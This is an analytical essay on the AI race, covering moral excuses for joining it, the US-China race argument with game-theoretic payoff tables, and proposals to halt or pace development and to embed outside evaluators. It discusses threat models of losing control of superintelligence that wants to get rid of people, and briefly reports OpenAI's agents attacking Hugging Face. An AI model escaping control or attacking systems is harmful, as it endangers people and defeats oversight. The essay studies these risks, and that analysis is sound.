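Bernard Williams described the best-known case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with small children and poor health, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who will pursue the research more zealously.

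Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, so they will normally tell George to accept. Williams doubted that this was right, and was sure that it was not obviously right. He objected that utilitarianism makes George as responsible for what the other man would do as for what George does himself. He also thought it unreasonable to expect someone to give up the convictions he has built his life on whenever other people's plans make that the most useful thing to do.

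A utilitarian can reply that George would be putting his own integrity ahead of other people's safety. If the zealous chemist perfects a weapon that George would have delayed, George's refusal does nothing for its victims. This is the strongest moral point in favour of careful AI companies. Many of their employees dislike the race and joined because they thought refusing would only make them feel better.

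But George has a better excuse than an AI company. The laboratory has one vacancy, so if he takes it, the other man can't. A new AI company doesn't take a rival's place in this way. OpenAI, for example, did not close when Anthropic opened. George also does good by working slowly, which is harder for an AI company that wants to influence its rivals. By Amodei's own account, such a company has to stay near the frontier, so it must work about as fast as its rivals unless they all agree to slow down. An individual researcher who takes an existing job at such a company is closer to George's position.

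Jonathan Glover examined the excuse two years later in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a symposium with M. J. Scott-Taggart. He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. The following week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the 100 bowls, a loss too small for any villager to notice. They leave pleased, believing they have harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. If six AI companies each add one point to everyone's risk, together they add six points, however negligible each considers its own share.

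Glover thought the excuse sometimes holds, because sometimes a refusal would change nothing. He was also reluctant to make it an absolute rule to stay out of wrongdoing when doing so leaves other people worse off. But he thought people often overlook side effects, such as how their taking part encourages others. Shapira's complaint about Anthropic is an example. Coxon's resignation also had side effects, drawing public replies from senior people at both companies and from politicians.

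Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that both act wrongly, because together they kill him. Similarly, if every AI company says that the others would build superintelligence without it, each may be right, but the companies as a group cannot use that excuse.

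A careful newcomer can answer that it makes things better, whereas Parfit's gunmen make no difference. If the forecasts are right, this is a good answer, and it may be enough to justify the newcomer when nobody can stop the group. A careful haulage firm might carry explosives through a town because a careless one would otherwise get the contract. Few people would blame the careful firm, but the residents could still reasonably ask the council to ban both firms' lorries.

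## Win the race or lose it to China: the argument between states

A government can bind every AI company on its territory, much as the council can ban both firms' lorries. But no authority stands above the United States and China, so each has to guess what the other will do. In its usual American form, the race argument has four premises:

1. China is trying to build superintelligence and could get there first.
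2. The first state to build it gains a decisive advantage over all the others.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk that comes from haste.
4. An agreement under which both states hold back is impossible.

If all four are true, the United States should race. Anyone who doubts (2) also has less reason to accept (3), because a Chinese lead is less frightening if other states can catch up.

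### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He expects progress to speed up so sharply once AI systems do most AI research that a lead of a few months could be decisive. According to Amadori and colleagues, he thinks the winner's capabilities could then include superhuman hacking and missile defence good enough to blunt a nuclear attack.

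Aschenbrenner expects the race to end in an agreement on American terms. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he wants it to offer to leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on who may build it. Like Bostrom, he also values a lead because the leader can use part of it to work on safety.

Amodei defended a similar strategy in 2024. In his version, a coalition of democracies would build AI quickly, restrict its rivals' access to chips, and offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, according to Transformer. Two years later he was calling for slower development.

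*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) acknowledges two further reasons for racing before arguing against it: the benefits of AI would come sooner, and safety researchers would have advanced models to study. Bostrom and Anthropic also give these reasons.

American policy has moved towards the race argument. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the government called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In September 2026 President Donald Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

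On 26 September, after three days of talks with President Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He said the country led China by a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". "SI" is short for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI of every kind.

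Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not regulations that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

Trump's claim about the size of the lead is in tension with his refusal to slow down. A state a year ahead could spend six months on safety and still finish first, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner recommends. Trump instead treats the lead as something to preserve. A defender could say that nobody knows how large the lead is, and that spies could wipe it out.

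### What China is trying to do

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum listed several conditions they would not expect in a real race: governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between the leading countries, and many developers let anyone download their best models.

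Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has even allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips under certain conditions, which would be odd if it believed its survival depended on winning.

The United States has since acted more as if it were in a race. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the limits on chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few H200 chips because it is trying to develop its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks China is probably many years behind.

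There is also evidence that China is competing hard. In 2017 its State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than \$53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited Wu's plan as a reason why an American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

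A company's roadmap does not show that its government has the same plan, and a state can want to lead in AI without wanting superintelligence. But premise (1) does not require a government programme, because Beijing could take control of such a system if Alibaba built it. The public record also contains little information about secret projects, although Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that either country could hide one, given the energy, chips and researchers it would need. On balance, the evidence supports the claim that Chinese companies are trying to catch up, but not the claim that the Chinese government is rushing to build superintelligence before anyone else.

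Chinese officials say they want the opposite. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a statement from the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Trump had already offered a cynical explanation in September: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". He may be right about the motive, but a state that is behind gains from a joint slowdown, so self-interest makes its offer more believable. The real worry is that it would use the slowdown to catch up.

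Premise (1) could also become true because Americans act on it. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the United States races, China would have a reason to race too, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

### Who benefits from the race story

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors have also studied how technology companies use the idea of a race with China, and one of the co-authors summarised the findings in Transformer. Companies used the idea to argue against regulation years before superintelligence seemed close. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, appearing before the US Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind its Chinese competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has since used the same argument against rules on copyrighted material.

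Other companies used the story to sell to the armed forces. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a \$249 million defence deal in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "America Must Win the AI War". The Pentagon's budget request for AI had grown from about \$800 million in 2021 to \$1.8 billion in 2024. Shortly after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. It reportedly manages more than \$1.5 billion.

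As with the companies' warnings about extinction, mixed motives are a reason to check the story, but they do not make it false. Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in the outcome exaggerated a foreign threat. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the story are sincere. Some also had no commercial interest in it. Researchers and officials who worried about catastrophic risk did much to bring about the American chip controls of 2022, and several of them were connected to institutions funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, as the publication discloses.

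### How decisive a lead would be

A decisive advantage means the leader could overpower every other state, including those with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions for this. The leader's military power would have to increase suddenly, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding an enemy's submarines or disabling its missiles before they launch.

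Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough for one state to dominate another. If AI improves in many steps, a state at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Long leads are also hard to keep. Followers can copy the leader's discoveries and train their own models on its output. They can also steal the model itself, since the leading companies reach only the second or third of five security levels, and stopping the most capable states would require the fifth. A desperate rival could also sabotage the leader's data centres. The political scientist James Fearon similarly argues that nuclear states could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

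Aschenbrenner answers that AI systems doing AI research could widen a small gap very quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen and call their own objections inconclusive. But they point out that very fast progress also makes humans more likely to lose control, and in that case no state has an advantage.

*The Manhattan Trap* uses a different strategy against the race argument. Katzke and Futerman accept premise (2) and also assume that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They then argue that a race would expose a state to three dangers in turn:

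- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. If its spies can steal the technology, it has less reason to attack, but then the leader loses its lead.
- **Loss of control.** A system that can defeat every army in the world can also defeat the army of the state that built it.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government.

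Katzke and Futerman conclude that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. This argument works against anyone who holds premise (2) in its strongest form. It does not work against a government that only wants to stay ahead in technology generally, a position they describe as the dominant view in American politics when they wrote.

The danger of war is also open to dispute. Rendall and colleagues think politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China and the United States might already fight over. A defender of racing can escape most of the trap by saying that a lead would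 be useful but not decisive, though there is then much less reason to hurry.

### Comparing a Chinese victory with a catastrophe

Premise (3) depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States doesn't build it, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese domination. A government that considers those two outcomes equally bad will build, because building cuts the chance of disaster from 20 to 10 percent.

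The answer can change if Chinese domination is bad but not as bad as extinction. Suppose China would be as likely to lose control as the United States. Holding back then leads to a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and an 18 percent chance of Chinese domination, while building leads to a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. On these numbers, the United States should build only if Chinese domination is more than 44 percent as bad as catastrophe (8 divided by 18). People would disagree about whether it is, and no forecast can settle that question.

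Officials may not make the comparison carefully. Wang, the man behind the newspaper advertisement, later wrote a paper with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

Defenders of racing fear that an authoritarian state could use superintelligence to make its rule permanent, which is a serious reason to prefer an American victory. Katzke and Futerman also prefer one if the United States remains a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would. A fast, secret project would put unprecedented power in the hands of one company, one project leader or one part of the security services. Defenders can reply that American courts and elections offer some protection that China lacks. That may well be true, but then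 the choice is between a higher and a lower risk of dictatorship, rather than between dictatorship and freedom.

The other half of premise (3) is the extra risk from haste. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it. This partly answers the point that safety research needs advanced models. They also observe that much of this research consists of safety tests, which, as Bostrom warned, are of little use unless a bad result can stop the work. Laws and treaties also take time, and better AI cannot speed them up much.

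Aschenbrenner would reply that the leading country can stop without losing the race. This is true only if its government chooses to use its lead that way. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment.

Rendall and colleagues count war, loss of control and defeat as the three dangers of racing. They assume that AGI could arrive soon and might lead quickly to superintelligence, but not that the winner is sure to gain a decisive advantage. They argue that only one country can win and that it might not be the United States. A defender of racing can fairly object that a country that stays out is even less likely to win. The danger of defeat counts against racing only if China would otherwise have held back, so this part of their case depends on their claims about China's aims. The danger they consider gravest, loss of control, does not depend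 on those claims.

### When restraint pays

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when two rival states would do better to hold back. In a simplified example, the United States and China each decide whether to race or hold back. Holding back together is worth 80 to each, winning is worth 100, losing 20 and catastrophe 0. If only one state races, it wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

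Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if anyone races. Racing alone is worth 100(1 − *r*), and holding back while the other side races is worth 20(1 − *r*). A mutual race is worth the average of the two, 60(1 − *r*). The table shows what each combination is worth to the United States, and the values for China are the same with the roles reversed.

| United States | China | Value to the US at 10% risk | Value to the US at 40% risk |
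|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 80 | 80 |
| Races | Restraint | 90 | 60 |
| Restraint | Races | 18 | 12 |
| Races | Races | 54 | 36 |

At a 10 percent risk, racing is best for the United States whatever China does. Racing gets it 90 instead of 80 if China holds back, and 54 instead of 18 if China races. China reasons the same way, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 54, although each would get 80 if both held back.

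At a 40 percent risk, each side still does better to race if the other races, but it does better to hold back if the other holds back, because mutual restraint is worth 80 and racing alone is worth 60. Game theorists call this an assurance game, since neither side wants to race unless it expects the other to. Restraint becomes the better reply to restraint once the risk rises above 20 percent, the point at which racing alone is worth exactly 80.

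The switching point depends on how much better winning is than mutual restraint. Someone who values mutual restraint at only 60, perhaps because it delays medical progress, would switch at 40 percent. The value of losing doesn't affect the switching point, which is surprising because so much of the race argument is about how terrible losing to China would be.

The fear of losing also affects how much the two sides have to trust each other. At a 40 percent risk, the United States should hold back only if it thinks China is at least 55 percent likely to do the same. If losing were worth 0 instead of 20, the United States would need to be 60 percent sure. With losing still worth 20 but a risk of 25 percent, just above the level at which mutual restraint becomes the better choice, it would need to be 86 percent sure. Two states could therefore both prefer mutual restraint and still race because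 they don't trust each other enough.

If China is certain to race, the example favours the defenders, because the United States does better by racing at either level of risk. The table assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one, which is probably too generous. But even if the risk were 10 percent with China racing alone, American entry would have to raise it above 70 percent for restraint to be the better choice. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that no state is ever in that situation, because its own behaviour influences its rival's.

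### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Defenders of racing usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, while critics try to show that it isn't one. Katzke and Futerman call it a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. Their payoffs for each state are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They suggest that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political collapse would make both states prefer restraint.

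That conclusion is too quick, because a 10 percent risk is not negligible, and racing is still the better choice at that level in the table above. Their case is stronger if the dangers accumulate. If a racing state faced a 10 percent chance of each of their three dangers in turn, the chance of at least one happening would be about 27 percent. That is past the point where racing stops being the better choice, provided each danger is as bad as catastrophe.

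Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 to a state, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and holding back alone 0. They first lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, but racing is still better whatever the other state does. They then lower racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Racing alone and mutual restraint are now equally good, so racing is no longer clearly best.

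Their conclusion depends on a tie, which in turn depends on doubts they themselves call inconclusive. They could have made a stronger case. They subtract the danger of catastrophe only when both states race, but a state that races alone can also lose control of its system. If they subtracted something for that danger too, restraint would be a state's better choice when the other state holds back.

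The most detailed model comes from Roussel and colleagues, who ask when pausing would serve a state's own interests. They assume, based on expert surveys, that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. With the payoffs in the table above, that risk is too low to make restraint worthwhile, but those payoffs put catastrophe only 20 points below losing. If catastrophe were worth less than about −33 instead of 0, a state would do better to show restraint when its rival does, even at a 15 percent risk.

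Roussel and colleagues let the cost of catastrophe vary and measure it against the value of winning safely. Suppose that the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. Their formulas then give these results:

- If catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race.
- If it costs between 1.6 and 8.9 times as much, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
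- If it costs more than 8.9 times as much, each state pauses whatever the other does.

The first threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8 if the winner's advantage over the loser is 30 percent smaller, or if the uncertainty about superintelligence doubles. When one state is well ahead, it could also pause while the other races in the hope of overtaking it, which is the outcome American opponents of a pause fear.

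The model shows that a pause can be in a state's interest, but it makes pausing look better than it is. It assumes that a pause eliminates the risk of catastrophe and that a state can still win while pausing. If both states pause, one still reaches superintelligence first, and does so safely, which is closer to a slow and perfectly safe race than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Their states choose only once and can only race or pause, so the critics' own model is binary too, although a real government could keep developing AI while spending more on safety. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, when American politicians face elections that reward short-term results.

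They argue that a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024, but concede that there currently seems to be little room for a pause. Trump's refusal to slow AI development is evidence against their argument. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. This is a reason to look closely at the choice of assumptions, though it does not affect the mathematics.

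### What the two governments have agreed

Premise (4) is that agreement is impossible. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

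On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

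In Shenzhen nine days later, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. The dispute over chips remained unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

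So the two countries can agree on some AI issues. None of these agreements limits how powerful a model either side may build, which is what restraint means in the table. Bessent said as much when he told CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies must stay ahead. A defender of the race argument can therefore accept that all of these agreements are possible and still hold that the important one, a limit on how powerful models may be, cannot be reached.

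The value of the small agreements depends on which game the two states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, better communication changes little, because each side would race even if it trusted the other completely. In an assurance game, mistrust is the main obstacle, so a working incident channel could make restraint more likely. A larger agreement would also need a way for each side to check that the other was complying.

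Even if no such agreement is possible, states could try deterrence instead of racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that each state threaten to sabotage any rival project that gets close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but could not work forever, because better chips and algorithms would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. It could also start a war if one state wrongly suspected another and fired missiles at one of its buildings.

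A less dangerous option is to do more safety research and give the results away. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, for much the same reason. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI easier to control may also make it more useful to a rival's army, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. But a government can share such methods without trusting the other side or stopping its own work, so it could do this even during a race.

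## The options left out: halting, pacing, limiting and withholding AI

Sharing safety research would let the AI race continue. Critics of the two-option arguments have also proposed four larger changes: halting work on superintelligence everywhere, slowing it down, building only tools with limited powers, and keeping dangerous models from the public. A single company could withhold its own dangerous models right away, while a worldwide halt would need at least the United States and China to take part.

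### An international halt

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for about two decades. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they limit the title's claim to superintelligence built with methods like today's. Developers train an AI system rather than designing its parts, so they cannot choose exactly what it will want. A superintelligence that wanted something its developers did not intend would have a motive to get rid of people and the means to do it. Engineers normally make a technology safe by learning from its failures, which they could not do after a failure that killed everyone.

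Under their proposal, governments would put every large collection of advanced chips under international monitoring and ban research into more powerful training methods. Since nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous, they suggest a limit as low as eight of the best 2024 chips. Researchers at their institute drafted a treaty in 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and checks how their owners use them. People could keep using existing AI systems.

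The drafters thought these measures would prevent superintelligence if countries adopted them straight away, but admitted that the political will did not exist. They also warned that technical progress could weaken the treaty. As training methods improve, a dangerous system needs fewer chips, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centres. This complicates the advice to save a pause for later, because a pause close to AGI may achieve more but would also need more intrusive policing.

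A halt would delay any medical progress that depends on better AI, and it would give governments close control over hardware that ordinary businesses use. If a country outside the treaty kept developing advanced AI, the members would have to tolerate it or stop it by force, which Yudkowsky would accept.

In October 2025 a group of experts and public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely, and strong public support for doing so. In the organisers' polling, 64 percent of people agreed and 5 percent favoured the status quo. The American politicians Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a law could stop every American company but no Chinese ones, so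 its supporters still need an answer to the race argument.

### Is "stop or die" a false dilemma?

The book's title covers only what happens if somebody builds superintelligence. "Stop or die" adds the claims that nobody will find much safer methods in time and that no measure short of a halt would make a real difference. If both claims are true, slower or more careful development would change only when everyone dies, so it is left out as an option.

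Yudkowsky and Soares can defend leaving out careful development as a conclusion they have argued for, rather than an oversight. It isn't worth considering if a careful company would kill everyone as surely as a careless one. They hope a halt would give people time to find another route, perhaps by making humans more intelligent first.

This defence is valid, but it requires near-certainty of catastrophe. If racing carries a 99 percent risk of catastrophe and slow, careful development carries 95 percent, slowing down is barely worth discussing. If the risks are 20 and 10 percent, slowing down halves the danger, and a slogan that omits it misleads people. The median respondent in the AI Impacts survey gave 10 percent, so a typical AI researcher should regard "stop or die" as a false dilemma. That researcher might still favour a halt, since a one-in-ten chance of extinction is enormous, but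 would have to argue for it by comparing risks, including the risk that the halt fails.

### Pacing

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The word spread through *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

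Amodei moved towards the same view during the year. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* that in January he considered slowing down fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he was urging the whole industry to slow down. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The head of a leading company came to support an option he had ruled out eight months earlier, which is a good reason to be cautious about claims that slowing down is impossible.

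His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders the sort of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Banks already work alongside resident supervisors in this way.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
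- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In November he added five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable, and a speed limit would slow the use of AI to build its successors.

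The speed limit is the most novel of these. Anthropic already waits 14 days before letting any new model that advances the frontier work on future models, except on safety research. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his proposal, Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

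A simplified example illustrates the comparison. Suppose that a new model takes six months to build, and that each model halves the time needed to build the next. The building times are 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. However many models there are, these times add up to no more than a year, so in theory an unlimited number of generations would fit into the first 12 months. A compulsory wait before each model starts work on the next one prevents this:

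| Waiting period | Models finished within two years |
|---|---|
| None | No limit |
| 14 days | 27 |
| 60 days | 7 |
| 90 days | 5 |

Real progress would never be unlimited, because experiments take time and chips are scarce. But the example suggests that Anthropic's 14-day rule would do little against runaway progress, while the wait Amodei wants from Congress could do a lot. However, the rule would limit the number of steps, not their size, so a company could respond by making each new model a bigger improvement.

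The main drawback of pacing is lost time, which matters more to a company whose rivals don't lose any. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It has also paused new frontier releases until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four models between mid-October and mid-November.

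Some critics think pacing asks for too little. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts they would constrain companies much. A company that cared little about safety could satisfy the law with a risk report that changed nothing. He points out that Anthropic keeps one framework to comply with California's law and another that it treats as its real policy.

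Others think it asks for too much. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* likens this to drug companies designing the approval process for their generic competitors. The worry is reasonable, since an audit that a large company can easily afford could ruin a small one. But Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they obey the rules. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for either.

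### Evaluators, lawsuits and reluctant governments

Embedded evaluators are the part of the plan that has advanced furthest. Six METR employees now have computers, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, much as the company's own risk assessors do, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover.

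Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has planned three levels, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest, where an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The companies also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. OpenAI made the same commitment as Anthropic, but Mowshowitz thinks neither has delivered the full access it promised.

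Even a perfect evaluator can only report that a company is going too fast. Companies need an agreement to slow down together, and antitrust law, which stops competitors from agreeing to compete less, has been an obstacle. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day he published it. The subscribers call this an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they cite the July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

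The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, but companies that use the replacement argument say this is useless or harmful. If both sides are right, slowing down alone is clearly legal but does not work. Companies might succeed by slowing down together, but it is not clear that the law allows this.

Governments could remove this obstacle. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" in his September essay. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies requesting an exemption, or to Congress regulating AI. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work, according to AP's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026).

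Altman's answer is more convincing for some kinds of cooperation than for others. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from running joint safety tests, sharing information and pooling resources, even when such work is clearly beneficial. An agreement to limit progress is legally riskier because it restricts what customers can buy. After Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause in 2026, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. A court may dismiss the subscribers' case, but even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers wary of further talks.

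The American government has not offered a waiver. Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and make a committee of independent directors responsible for the results. The accord creates no legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

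The accord still shows that some coordination is possible, because six fierce competitors agreed on the same list of controls 17 days after Amodei's essay, with a hostile president in the room. But it does not limit speed, and such a limit would cost the companies much more.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times also criticized Amodei's plan, calling it an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping chips from it. Some American politicians are more receptive. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of what they consider the three strongest state laws on frontier AI called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all".

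### How anyone would check

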